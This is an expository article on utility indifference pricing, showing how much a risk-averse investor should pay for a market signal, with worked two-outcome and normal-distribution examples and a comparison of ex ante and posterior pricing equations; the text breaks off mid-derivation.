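# How much an investor should pay for information: utility indifference pricing of a signal

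## Setting up the choice between buying a signal and trading without it

Utility indifference pricing is a method for finding the most an investor should pay for a signal before trading on it. A signal here means an observation, available for a fee, that is statistically related to an asset's future value, such as an analyst's earnings forecast or a summary of what customers are writing online about a new product. The investor can trade on what she already knows, or pay the fee and trade on the signal as well. Her indifference price is the fee at which the highest expected utility she can achieve is the same either way.

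Chau, Cosso and Fontana, in *The value of informational arbitrage* (2018), trace the idea to work in information economics that began in the late 1960s. The best-known economic treatment of costly information is *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), in which Grossman and Stiglitz asked what happens when everybody in the market faces the same choice of whether to buy information. Mathematicians took up the idea around the turn of the century. In *Quantifying the value of initial investment information* (2000), Amendinger, Becherer and Schweizer defined the "subjective fair value" of information as the payment that exactly cancels the advantage it brings.

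### The market and the investor

The setup needs only two assets, one safe and one risky. We assume a zero interest rate, so the safe asset keeps its value. The risky asset costs $P$ today and will be worth an unknown amount $v$ at the end of the period. The investor starts with wealth $W$, holds $\phi$ units of the risky asset and leaves the rest of her money in the safe one, so she ends with $W + \phi(v - P)$. A negative $\phi$ is a short sale, in which she borrows units, sells them and buys them back later. A seller offers her a signal $s$ for a fee $c$.

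The signal can be almost anything relevant to $v$. It might be $v$ observed with random error, or the date when the asset's behaviour will change. *Utility Maximization and Indifference Value under Risk and Information Constraints* (2016) considers an investor who knows such a date in advance, for instance because she knows when interest rates will move.

Suppose that the risky asset costs $100 and will end at either $120 or $80. The investor's *prior* is the set of probabilities she holds before seeing the signal, here 60% for $120 and 40% for $80. Her *posterior* is the set of probabilities she holds after using Bayes' rule to update the prior on the signal. If the signal is favourable 75% of the time when the asset is going to rise, and 25% of the time when it is going to fall, then a favourable signal raises her probability of $120 from 60% to about 82%, and an unfavourable one lowers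 it to about 33%. Brody and Law (2018), in *Theory of Information Pricing*, define the provision of information as this conversion of a prior into a posterior.

*Expected utility* is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. Under the prior, an investor with $1,000 who buys one unit of the risky asset has expected utility $0.6\,U(1020) + 0.4\,U(980)$. For a risk-averse investor, $U$ rises with wealth at a decreasing rate, so losing a dollar lowers utility more than gaining a dollar raises it.

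*Constant absolute risk aversion* is exponential utility, $U(w) = -e^{-aw}$, where the coefficient $a$ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. (The utilities are negative, but only their order matters.) Under it, the amount she holds in the risky asset does not depend on her wealth. With $a = 0.01$ per dollar, she would hold the same number of units with $1,000 as with $1 million. This is implausible for real people, but it is convenient because paying the fee makes her poorer without changing how much of the asset she then buys.

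The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the guaranteed amount the investor values as much as the gamble. With $a = 0.01$, an even chance of winning or losing $20 has a certainty equivalent of about minus $2, so she would pay about $2 to get rid of it.

### Two maximisation problems and one equation

Without the signal the investor must fix her position in advance:

$$u_0(W) = \max_{\phi}\; E\big[\,U(W + \phi\,(v - P))\,\big].$$

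With the signal she may choose a different position for each value of $s$, but the fee has come out of her wealth:

$$u_1(W - c) = E\Big[\max_{\phi}\; E\big[\,U(W - c + \phi\,(v - P))\,\big|\,s\,\big]\Big].$$

The inner expectation uses the posterior. The outer one averages over the signal's possible values, weighted by the probabilities she currently assigns to them. The comparison is *ex ante* because she decides whether to buy the signal before she knows its value. Grossman and Stiglitz state explicitly that a trader pays before observing the signal, but Brody and Law dispute this way of making the comparison.

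*The Price of Information* (Jaimungal and Shi, 2024) combines the two problems into one. The investor first chooses $H$, which is 1 if she buys the signal and 0 if she doesn't, and pays $H$ times the fee. Her position may then depend on $H$ times the signal. If $H$ is 0, that product is 0 whatever the signal, so her position is a single number. Buying therefore changes only her wealth and what her position may depend on.

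The indifference price is the root $c$ of

$$u_1(W - c) = u_0(W).$$

The investor should accept any fee below her indifference price and refuse any fee above it. Some of the literature instead reports the gain in utility, $u_1(W) - u_0(W)$, but as Chau and colleagues point out, this gain is measured in units of utility, which no seller uses to quote a fee.

In the example the equation has a solution by hand. If the investor thinks the chance of a rise is $q$, then $\phi$ units give her expected utility

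$$-e^{-aW}\big[\,q\,e^{-20a\phi} + (1-q)\,e^{20a\phi}\,\big].$$

She wants the bracket to be as small as possible. The best position is $\phi = \ln\!\big(q/(1-q)\big)/(40a)$, and the bracket then equals $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. With $a = 0.01$ this gives:

| What she has seen | Probability of seeing it | Chance of a rise | Units held | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | 60% | 1.01 | 0.9798 |
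| Favourable signal | 55% | 82% | 3.76 | 0.7714 |
| Unfavourable signal | 45% | 33% | −1.73 | 0.9428 |

The average bracket with the signal is $0.55 \times 0.7714 + 0.45 \times 0.9428 = 0.8485$. Setting the two expected utilities equal leaves $e^{ac} = 0.9798/0.8485$, and so $c$ is about $14.40. Certainty equivalents give the same answer. The chance to trade is worth about $2 to her without the signal and about $16.40 with a free one, and the fee is the difference. (Subtracting like this works because utility is exponential. For other utility functions she has to solve the equation.)

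The signal raises her expected profit by about $27, but she will pay at most $14.40 for it because it also leads her to make much larger bets, and she dislikes the added risk. This price does not depend on her prior. An investor who began with even odds, and who would therefore hold nothing without the signal, would also pay up to $14.40.

### Why the price is never negative, and when it is zero

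An investor who has the signal can always ignore it, so having it for nothing cannot make her worse off. The formal version is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds close forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The proof takes one line. Write $g(\phi, s)$ for the probability of signal $s$ times the expected utility of position $\phi$ given $s$. Then

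$$u_1(W) = \sum_s \max_\phi\, g(\phi, s) \;\ge\; \max_\phi \sum_s g(\phi, s) = u_0(W).$$

On the left she picks the best position for each signal, but on the right she has to use the same position for all of them. Whichever position she uses, each term of the sum on the right is no larger than the matching term on the left.

The two sides are equal only if a single position is best after every possible signal. This can happen because the signal is unrelated to the market, in which case, Chau and colleagues note, it is never attractive to buy. But a relevant signal can also be worthless. Suppose that the investor in the example can hold either one unit or none. With $a = 0.01$, she wants the unit whenever the chance of a rise is above about 55%. If she receives a signal that is right 52% of the time, an unfavourable reading lowers her estimate of that chance from 60% to 58%, and a favourable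 one raises it, so she wants the unit either way. She has learned something about the asset, but the signal is worth nothing to her because it cannot change her decision.

Skyrms sets out the theorem's conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Making the observation must not alter the thing observed, as it does when a man strikes his last match to make sure it is dry. In a market, this means that the investor takes asset prices as given. If dealers found out that she had bought the signal and quoted her worse prices, $P$ would differ between the two problems and the inequality would no longer follow. She might well pay to convince dealers that she had not bought it. She must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best position, unlike Skyrms's compulsive loser, who reads the evidence correctly and picks the worst act available. And she needs definite probabilities, because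 *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not carry over to agents whose beliefs are imprecise. The textbook investor, who is small and Bayesian, meets all these conditions. The condition on prices is the most likely to fail in practice, since a fund that makes large trades moves prices whether or not anyone knows it has bought a signal.

### Why there is only one root

Suppose $u_1$ is continuous and strictly increasing in wealth. At a fee of zero, $u_1(W)$ is at least as large as $u_0(W)$, by Good's theorem. As the fee $c$ rises, $u_1(W - c)$ falls, while $u_0(W)$ stays the same because an investor who does not buy the signal pays no fee. The two are therefore equal at no more than one fee.

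Chau and colleagues prove that the indifference price exists and is unique under two main conditions. The informed investor's expected utility must be finite, and it must fall below $u_0(W)$ when the fee leaves her with the least starting wealth that market rules allow. They show that the second condition always holds for an investor who cannot go into debt. It can fail when she has a line of credit and the signal is good enough to yield a riskless profit, because she may then do better than an uninformed investor even if she starts out owing money.

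The example breaks down in a similar way if the signal is always right. The investor then knows which way the asset will go and can bring the bracket as close to zero as she likes by taking a large enough position, so no finite fee offsets the gain. In Brody and Law's two-outcome example, some readings of the signal also reveal the asset's future value exactly, and they conclude that the price of such a reading should be infinite if short selling is unlimited. A real investor would reach a credit limit long before that point.

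### One investor's price and a market's equilibrium

Brody and Law give a well-known informal argument that an indifference price must exist, and they credit the approach to Grossman and Stiglitz. If the signal were free and improved results on average, every investor would want it, so it must be worth something. If it were too expensive, nobody would buy it. There is therefore some fee in between at which investors are indifferent between buying the signal and trading without it.

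Two different claims fit that description. The first is about a single investor who cannot affect market prices. Her wealth, her beliefs and the asset's price are fixed, and the fee is the unknown. As before, her expected utility with the signal falls as the fee rises, while her expected utility without it stays constant. The fee at which the two are equal is her reservation price, which is $14.40 in the example.

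The other claim concerns the whole market. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the cost of the signal is given, and the share of traders who buy it adjusts. If informed traders do better after paying the fee, some uninformed traders buy the signal, and if they do worse, some informed traders stop buying it. Grossman and Stiglitz give two reasons why the informed traders' advantage shrinks as their share grows. Their orders move the asset's price, so anyone who watches the price learns part of what they know, and each informed trader has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. An information-market equilibrium is a share at which the two groups have equal expected utility after the fee is paid, or at which nobody buys because the signal is not worth the fee, or everybody buys because it is still worth more than the fee.

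Suppose the seller charges $10 for the signal and the market is full of investors exactly like the one in the example. Each calculates that the signal is worth $14.40 at today's prices, so each buys it. If the signal is favourable, they all try to hold 3.76 units of the asset instead of the 1.01 they would have held without it. Their demand pushes the price above $100, and the rise lets investors who did not pay infer that the signal was favourable. The $14.40 valuation therefore fails when all of them buy the signal, although it would be correct for a single buyer.

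Let $c(\lambda)$ be an investor's indifference price for the signal when a share $\lambda$ of traders already has it. Her reservation price is $c(\lambda)$ at the current $\lambda$. In an interior equilibrium, $c(\lambda)$ equals the posted fee, so the next trader is indifferent between buying the signal and trading without it. The informal argument is right about the fee for a given $\lambda$, but it does not establish that an equilibrium $\lambda$ exists. Grossman and Stiglitz show that without noise in the market, there may be none.

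Saying that investors are indifferent also assumes that they are alike. Doubling the risk aversion in the example halves the reservation price to about $7.20, so no single fee leaves both kinds of investor indifferent in the same market. Grossman and Stiglitz avoid this problem by assuming that all traders are identical before any of them decides whether to buy the signal.

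## Computing the price when returns are normal and risk aversion is constant

Exponential utility let us solve the problem by hand when the asset had only two possible final values. It also gives a short formula when the asset's value is normally distributed, as Grossman and Stiglitz assume in their market model.

Suppose the investor's prior for $v$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The signal is the asset's value plus an error, $s = v + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent of $v$ and normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. She can buy or short as many units as she likes, and her orders do not move $P$. For now, we assume the interest rate is zero.

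### The derivation

Most of the work rests on one fact. If $X$ is normal with mean $M$ and variance $V$, then

$$E\big[-e^{-aX}\big] = -\exp\!\big(-aM + \tfrac12 a^2 V\big).$$

The certainty equivalent of a normal gamble is therefore $M - \tfrac12 aV$, its mean minus a penalty for its variance. This formula requires both exponential utility and normality.

**Without the signal.** If she holds $\phi$ units, her final wealth is normal with mean $W + \phi(\mu - P)$ and variance $\phi^2\sigma^2$. Its certainty equivalent, $W + \phi(\mu-P) - \tfrac12 a\phi^2\sigma^2$, is a quadratic in $\phi$. Because nothing limits her position, she can go to the top of it:

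$$\phi_0 = \frac{\mu - P}{a\sigma^2}, \qquad u_0(W) = -\exp\!\Big(-aW - \frac{(\mu-P)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

**With the signal.** Once she has read $s$, Bayes' rule gives her a normal posterior with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$:

$$m = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,\mu + \sigma^2 s}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{\sigma^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

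The mean depends on $s$ but the variance does not, so a startling signal leaves her exactly as uncertain as a dull one. That is a peculiarity of the normal distribution, and the next step relies on it. Her problem is now the old one with $m$, $\tau^2$ and $W - c$ in place of $\mu$, $\sigma^2$ and $W$. She holds $(m-P)/(a\tau^2)$ units, and her expected utility given $s$ is

$$-\exp\!\Big(-a(W-c) - \frac{(m-P)^2}{2\tau^2}\Big).$$

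**Averaging over signals.** Before she reads the signal, $m$ is itself a normal random variable. Its mean is $\mu$, since a Bayesian cannot expect to revise her estimate in a particular direction. Its variance is $\sigma^2 - \tau^2$, the part of the asset's variance that the signal removes. Write $y = m - P$, $d = \mu - P$ and $b^2 = \sigma^2 - \tau^2$. The average she needs is

$$E\big[e^{-y^2/2\tau^2}\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi b^2}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{y^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{(y-d)^2}{2b^2}\Big)\,dy.$$

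Since $\tau^2 + b^2 = \sigma^2$, completing the square turns the exponent into

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau^2b^2}\Big(y - \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\,d\Big)^2 - \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is a bell curve with variance $\tau^2b^2/\sigma^2$, so it integrates to $\sqrt{2\pi\tau^2b^2/\sigma^2}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{2\pi b^2}$ leaves $\tau/\sigma$. The second term does not involve $y$ and comes outside the integral. Hence

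$$u_1(W-c) = -e^{-a(W-c)}\;\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\mu-P)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

**The ratio and the root.** Nearly everything cancels when we divide by $u_0(W)$:

$$\frac{u_1(W-c)}{u_0(W)} = e^{ac}\,\frac{\tau}{\sigma}.$$

At the indifference price this ratio is 1, so

$$c = \frac{1}{2a}\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance she faces without the signal, and the denominator is the variance she faces with it. Because her utility is exponential, the fee multiplies her expected utility by $e^{ac}$ whatever position she takes.

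Jaimungal and Shi prove the same result for an asset whose price change has a known drift, a part that the signal reveals exactly, and a remainder that nobody can forecast. If the revealed part has variance $\sigma_Y^2$ and the remainder $\sigma_Z^2$, their one-period theorem gives

$$c = \frac{1}{2a}\ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Z^2}\Big).$$

The noisy forecast also fits this form. It removes $\sigma^2 - \tau^2$ of the variance and leaves $\tau^2$, so the ratio inside the logarithm is $1 + (\sigma^2 - \tau^2)/\tau^2 = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. In terms of the forecast's error variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, this ratio equals $1 + \sigma^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

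### A worked example

Brody and Law illustrate a different pricing rule from this one with a normal asset that costs 1 today and has a prior mean of 1.1 and a prior variance of 0.2. The signal's error also has variance 0.2, and the investor has $a = 0.1$ and starts with 10. Their interest rate is positive, with a discount factor $\delta$ of 0.95, so 0.95 in the safe asset today becomes 1 at the end of the period.

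Interest changes the formula in one place. Final wealth is now $(W-c)/\delta + \phi(v - P/\delta)$. The asset has to beat $P/\delta$, about 1.053, where before it had to beat $P$, but the asset's price cancelled out of the ratio anyway. The fee does not cancel. Each unit she pays today costs her $1/\delta$ at the end, and so

$$c = \frac{\delta}{2a}\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

Without the signal she holds $(1.1 - 1.053)/(0.1\times0.2)$, or about 2.4 units. The signal halves the variance to 0.1, and her position then depends heavily on what she reads:

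| Signal | Posterior mean | Units held |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (one standard deviation low) | 0.78 | −26.9 |
| 1.10 (as expected) | 1.10 | 4.7 |
| 1.73 (one standard deviation high) | 1.42 | 36.4 |

Even a signal that exactly matches her expectation doubles her position, because she expects the same return with less uncertainty. The price is $(0.95/0.2)\ln 2$, or 3.29.

That is a third of her wealth, and the signal is worth that much only if she can borrow heavily. She would need to borrow about 30 to pay for her position after the high signal, and she would short 27 units after the low one. If she could neither borrow nor short, she would pay less, because those limits would restrict her informed positions but not the 2.4 units she holds without the signal. The normal distribution also gives the asset about a 0.7% chance of ending below zero, which cannot happen to a share.

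The signal raises her expected profit by about 9.6 in today's money, roughly three times what she will pay for it. In this model the price can never exceed half the extra expected profit, because that profit is at least $(\sigma^2/\tau^2 - 1)/a$ before discounting and $\ln x$ is never more than $x - 1$. *The Value of Information* (2026) makes the general point that risk-averse informed traders will pay less than their expected gain, but adds that a second effect of risk aversion can raise what they will pay, because profits that tend to arrive when investors most need money are worth more than their average. The investor here has no other risky income for trading profits to offset, so only the first effect applies.

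The next table varies the noise and the risk aversion and keeps everything else fixed.

| Variance of the signal's error | Variance left after the signal | Price, $a = 0.05$ | Price, $a = 0.1$ | Price, $a = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.133 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 6.58 | 3.29 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 10.44 | 5.22 | 2.61 |
| 0.02 | 0.018 | 22.78 | 11.39 | 5.70 |

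At $a = 0.1$, halving the error variance adds less than 3.29 to the price, but nearly that much once the error is small. The price therefore rises slowly but without limit as the signal approaches perfect accuracy. A larger prior variance also raises the price, because the same forecast then removes a larger share of the uncertainty. With a prior variance of 0.4 and an error variance of 0.2, she would pay 5.22.

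### Why the expected return drops out

Neither $\mu$ nor $P$ appears in the formula. This is surprising, because we might expect a signal about a very attractive asset to be worth more than a signal about a mediocre one.

Think of her informed position as the $\phi_0$ units she would have held anyway plus an adjustment that she makes after reading the signal. She chose $\phi_0$ so that a little more or a little less of the asset would make no difference to her expected utility. If she already holds a lot of the asset, an extra dollar matters less to her when the asset does well, because she is richer then. With exponential utility, the value she puts on an extra dollar is proportional to $e^{-a\phi_0 v}$. Multiplying her prior by this weight gives another normal distribution, with the same variance and with mean

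$$\mu - a\sigma^2\phi_0 = P.$$

So once she holds $\phi_0$, the asset is a fair bet to her at the margin, however attractive it was at first. The signal is worth what she can gain by adjusting her stake in that bet, which depends only on the asset's variance and the signal's accuracy. The same reweighting turns any prior in the two-outcome example into even odds, so the price there did not depend on the prior either.

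Raising the prior mean in the worked example from 1.1 to 1.5 makes trading more valuable to the investor but doesn't change the price of the signal. Without the signal, she now holds 22.4 units, and the chance to trade is worth 4.75 to her today, up from 0.05. With a free signal, it is worth 8.05, up from 3.35. The price of the signal is the difference between the values with and without it, which is 3.29 for both prior means.

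### Why a more risk-averse investor pays less

In this model, more risk-averse investors pay less for information, even though it reduces risk, because they trade less. An investor with $a = 0.2$ holds half as many units after every signal as one with $a = 0.1$. The signal therefore changes her position by half as much, and she will pay half as much for it.

Let $\theta = a\phi$ be her position $\phi$ multiplied by her risk aversion $a$. She can choose $\theta$ as freely as $\phi$, and once the problem is written in terms of $\theta$, $a$ appears only in the products $aW$ and $ac$. The wealth term cancels, so the indifference equation determines $ac$, and $c$ must be proportional to $1/a$. This argument requires exponential utility and the freedom to trade any amount, but not normal returns.

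The effect can reverse when the investor can't choose how much to hold. In the two-outcome example, where the signal is right 75% of the time, an investor who can hold only one unit or none would pay \$3.11 for the signal if $a = 0.001$, \$4.09 if $a = 0.01$ and \$5.17 if $a = 0.02$. All three investors would buy the unit without the signal, so it helps them mainly by warning them of a likely \$20 loss. The most risk-averse investor pays the most for that warning.

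Treich (1997), in *Risk tolerance and value of information in the standard portfolio model*, shows that among investors who divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one, the more risk-tolerant value information more. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2017), in *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases*, prove a related result that also covers other utility functions. They call one investor uniformly less risk-averse than another if her risk aversion at any wealth is no greater than the other's at any wealth. They show that if the more risk-averse investor would buy a signal at some level of wealth, the less risk-averse one would buy it at every level.

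The argument treats the whole plan as a single gamble. The cautious investor pays the fee, reads the signal and takes her best position, and she prefers this to keeping her wealth as it is. A bolder investor accepts any gamble that a more cautious one accepts, so she would copy the plan exactly if she had to. She can probably do better by choosing her own positions, which makes the purchase more attractive to her.

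The argument assumes that no available investment has a positive expected return before the signal arrives, so both investors would hold nothing without the signal. The one-unit example violates this assumption because the unit already has an expected profit of \$4. Those investors would hold a risky asset without the signal, so comparing the plan with a sure amount of wealth is no longer enough to establish the conclusion.

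Cabrales and colleagues also rate an information purchase by the risk aversion $a$ at which an investor with exponential utility is just willing to buy. The signal in the worked example rates 0.1 when it costs 3.29 and 0.2 when it costs 1.65, so halving the price doubles the risk aversion at which an investor is just willing to buy.

### Several assets and several signals

Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, extends the formula to any number of assets and signals. Let $v$ now be a list of asset values and $s$ a list of signals, all jointly normal. Write $\Sigma_v$ for the covariance matrix of the values before the signals arrive and $\Sigma_{v|s}$ for their covariance matrix afterwards. With a zero interest rate, the price is

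$$c = \frac{I(v;s)}{a}, \qquad I(v;s) = \frac12\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_v}{\det\Sigma_{v|s}}.$$

$I(v;s)$ is the mutual information between the values and the signals, the average reduction in uncertainty about $v$ from observing $s$. It is in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The determinant replaces the variance used for a single asset and accounts for correlations, so two assets that always move together do not count as two separate sources of uncertainty.

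The proof follows the steps above with matrices in place of variances. The informed investor holds $(a\Sigma_{v|s})^{-1}(m - P)$, and the Gaussian integral gives $\sqrt{\det\Sigma_{v|s}/\det\Sigma_v}$ instead of $\tau/\sigma$. The expected returns, the asset prices and her wealth drop out again.

In the worked example, the signal halves the variance, so the mutual information is $\tfrac12\ln 2$, which is about 0.347 nats or exactly half a bit. Dividing by the risk aversion coefficient of 0.1 gives 3.47 in end-of-period money, and discounting gives 3.29 again.

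The identity is most useful when signals overlap. Suppose a second analyst forecasts the same asset with an independent error of the same size. The two forecasts together are equivalent to one forecast with half the error variance, so the pair is worth 5.22. The second forecast adds only 1.93, although it would be worth 3.29 on its own. If the second analyst covered an unrelated asset with the same variance, the pair would be worth 6.58, twice the value of one forecast.

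A signal can also be worthless alone but valuable in combination with another. Suppose half the variance of the first analyst's error comes from a faulty data source, and someone offers to reveal that part of the error. An investor without the analyst's forecast would learn nothing about the asset from this. For an investor who has the forecast, the correction halves the error variance and is worth 1.93.

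The price also depends on which assets she can trade. If she can trade only a second asset, whose value has a correlation of 0.8 with that of the asset in the forecast, the forecast is worth 1.83 to her. If she can trade the first asset, adding the second does not raise the price above 3.29, because the forecast contains no information about the second asset beyond what it implies about the first.

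An investor gains $1/a$ from every nat, however many she already has. Rice points out that if a seller charges a fixed rate per nat, she will therefore want all the information on offer when the rate is below $1/a$ and none when it is above. With the example's risk aversion and discount factor, the threshold is 9.50 per nat.

To use the identity, an investor has to know the mutual information, and estimates of it from data tend to be too high. She must also take asset prices as given, have constant absolute risk aversion and face normally distributed values. The last condition fails in the two-outcome example, where the signal provides 0.126 nats under the 60% prior and 0.131 nats under even odds. Dividing by $a = 0.01$ gives \$12.58 and \$13.08, but the correct price is about \$14.40 under both priors.

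## Choosing whether to compare before or after the signal is seen

Every price so far comes from comparing two plans before the investor knows what the signal will be. Brody and Law object that this produces the same fee for every reading of the signal, whether it points to a collapse or matches what she already believed. They write three versions of the indifference equation, reject two and use the last to price information.

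### Three equations

Let $X_0$ be the investor's final wealth if she trades on her prior alone. Let $X_s$ be her final wealth if she pays $c$, reads the signal $s$ and takes the position that is then best. The *mixed* equation is

$$E[U(X_0)] = E[U(X_s)\,|\,s].$$

The left side uses the prior and the right side uses the posterior, so an investor who has not seen the news is compared with one who has. The *ex ante* equation averages over the signal on the right as well:

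$$E[U(X_0)] = E[U(X_s)].$$

This is $u_1(W-c) = u_0(W)$ in different letters. Brody and Law credit it to Grossman and Stiglitz. Their own proposal, the *posterior* equation, judges both portfolios with the signal in hand:

$$E[U(X_0)\,|\,s] = E[U(X_s)\,|\,s].$$

Here we calculate the expected utility, given $s$, of the portfolio the investor would have chosen without seeing the signal. The fee that solves this equation depends on $s$, so the solution is a signal-contingent price, with a fee for each value of $s$.

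The posterior equation has a respectable pedigree outside finance. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, define the value of a piece of news in any decision problem by the same comparison. They take the action that is best under the posterior and the action that was best under the prior, and subtract the expected utility of the second from that of the first, using the posterior for both. This difference cannot be negative. If utility is measured in money, they interpret it as the most she could have paid for the news without regretting the purchase. (She judges regret when she reads the signal. She may still regret the trade when she learns what the asset is worth.)

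### Who proposed the mixed equation?

Brody and Law reject the mixed equation because bad news can give it a negative solution. An uninformed investor may have high hopes for an asset that an informed one knows is doomed, and "ignorance can make people happy". They are right to reject the equation, but they mistakenly attribute it to Amendinger, Becherer and Schweizer's *A monetary value for initial information in portfolio optimization* (2003).

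Amendinger and colleagues define the fee as the amount that balances the informational advantage "in terms of maximal expected utility". Chau and colleagues, who build on their work, write the price as $\pi(v)$, which depends on the investor's wealth $v$ and not on what the information turns out to be. She chooses between two plans before she sees the signal, which is the ex ante comparison. Grossman and Stiglitz make the same comparison as Amendinger and colleagues, and Good's theorem guarantees that neither can produce a negative price.

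### The equations applied to one asset

In Brody and Law's example, an asset costs 0.5 and will be worth 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4. The seller observes this value plus an error, which is 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, so the signal is 0, 1 or 2. A signal of 0 means that the asset will be worthless, and a signal of 2 means that it will be worth 1. A signal of 1 raises the chance that it will be worth 1 from 60% to 78%. The investor has $a = 0.1$, starts with 5, and can neither borrow nor sell short. The discount factor is 0.95.

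Without the signal, she buys

$$\phi_0 = \frac{1}{0.1}\ln\frac{0.6\times 0.474}{0.4\times 0.526} = 3.00$$

units, where 0.526 is the asset's price plus interest and 0.474 is 1 minus that. They cost her 1.50. The other 3.50 earns interest and becomes 3.68, so she ends with 3.68 if the asset is worthless and 6.68 if it isn't. Her expected utility is

$$-\big(0.4\,e^{-0.368} + 0.6\,e^{-0.668}\big) = -0.584.$$

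If she buys the signal, she has $x = 5 - c$ left to invest. After a 0, she puts it all in the safe asset and ends with $1.053x$. After a 2, she spends it all on the risky asset and doubles her money. After a 1, she would like to hold 11.5 units of the risky asset, more than she can afford, so she again spends everything on it. She then doubles her money with probability 7/9 and loses it all with probability 2/9.

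If the signal is 0, the mixed equation requires $e^{-0.1053x} = 0.584$. This gives $x = 5.11$ and a fee of about $-0.11$, so the seller would have to pay her to take the news. Yet the news lets her avoid spending 1.50 on a worthless asset. The posterior equation gives a fee of 1.50, which is sensible because she ends with 3.68 whether she pays that fee or buys the asset without the news.

| Signal | Probability | Chance the asset is worth 1 | Fee from the mixed equation | Fee from the posterior equation |
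|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0% | −0.11 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 54% | 78% | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 18% | 100% | 2.31 | 1.66 |
| Average | | | 1.02 | 1.10 |

Brody and Law report 1.51, 0.71 and 1.65 for the posterior fees, within 0.01 of these. They offer the average, 1.10, as a flat rate for a seller who doesn't want to vary the fee with each reading.

The ex ante fee is a single number. With $x = 5 - c$, it solves

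$$0.28\,e^{-0.1053x} + 0.12 + 0.60\,e^{-0.2x} = 0.584.$$

The first term covers a signal of 0. The 0.12 is the probability that she reads a 1, puts everything into the asset and loses it all. The last term covers every case in which the asset ends at 1, because she doubles her money then whether she read a 1 or a 2. Solving numerically gives $x = 3.85$, so $c$ is about 1.15.

### Indifferent to the schedule, but not to its average

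The posterior equation is consistent with the ex ante one. If we multiply the posterior equation for each signal by that signal's probability and add the results, the left side becomes $E[U(X_0)]$, her expected utility without the signal. The right side becomes her expected utility if she agrees in advance to pay 1.50, 0.72 or 1.66, depending on the signal. The two sides are equal, so before she sees the signal she is indifferent between agreeing to this payment schedule and trading without the signal. This holds for any utility function and any trading limits.

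More surprisingly, the same is true of the mixed schedule. It leaves her with expected utility of $-0.584$ after each signal, so her average across signals is also $-0.584$. The fee of $-0.11$ after bad news is a small insurance payment to her in a contract that also charges 2.31 for the best news, though it would be absurd as a valuation of the bad news alone. She would be indifferent to the contract as a whole. There are infinitely many such schedules, so ex ante indifference determines a single price only if we also require the fee to be the same after every signal.

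The investor is not indifferent if the seller charges the average of a schedule as a flat fee. In this example the average is 1.10 and she would pay up to 1.15, so she buys and the seller has charged too little.

In the normal example of the previous section the error goes the other way. Her certainty equivalent there is quadratic in her position, so holding $\phi_0$ units when $\phi_s$ would be best costs her $\tfrac12 a\tau^2(\phi_s - \phi_0)^2$ at the end of the period. Discounting this gives Brody and Law's fee,

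$$c_s = \tfrac12\,a\,\delta\,\tau^2(\phi_s-\phi_0)^2 = \frac{\delta\,\tau^2}{2a\,\sigma_\varepsilon^4}\Big(s - \frac{P}{\delta}\Big)^2.$$

She would pay 4.07 after the low signal of 0.47, 0.03 after the expected signal of 1.10, and 5.49 after the high signal of 1.73. The average over all signals is 4.78, but the ex ante fee is 3.29, so she would refuse a flat fee of 4.78 before she sees the signal.

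The formula also shows that the posterior fee does not measure how much she learns. Brody and Law measure learning by relative entropy, which is the average, under the posterior, of the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density. She learns least from a signal of 1.10, about 0.097 nats, and pays 0.03 for it. She learns slightly more from a signal of 1.053, about 0.098 nats, but would pay nothing for it because it equals the asset's price plus interest and leaves her position unchanged.

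### Is the ex ante fee always below the average?

Brody and Law conclude from Jensen's inequality that the ex ante fee is a lower bound on their flat rate, which is the average fee. This holds in the normal example for all parameters, because the ex ante fee is $\tfrac{\delta}{2a}\ln(\sigma^2/\tau^2)$, the average fee is at least $\tfrac{\delta}{2a}(\sigma^2/\tau^2 - 1)$, and $\ln x \le x - 1$. But it fails in their own two-outcome example, where the ex ante fee is 1.15 and the average fee is 1.10.

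To find out what went wrong, write $V_s(x)$ for her best expected utility when she has read $s$ and has $x$ to invest, $p_s$ for the probability of $s$, and $\bar c$ for the ex ante fee. She is indifferent both to the flat fee and to the schedule, so

$$\sum_s p_s V_s(W - \bar c) = \sum_s p_s V_s(W - c_s).$$

Because she is risk-averse, each $V_s$ is concave and lies below its tangents. Taking the tangent at $W - c_s$ gives

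$$V_s(W-\bar c) \le V_s(W-c_s) + V_s'(W-c_s)\,(c_s - \bar c).$$

Weighting by $p_s$ and summing, the utilities cancel and we are left with

$$\bar c \;\le\; \frac{\sum_s p_s\,V_s'(W-c_s)\,c_s}{\sum_s p_s\,V_s'(W-c_s)}.$$

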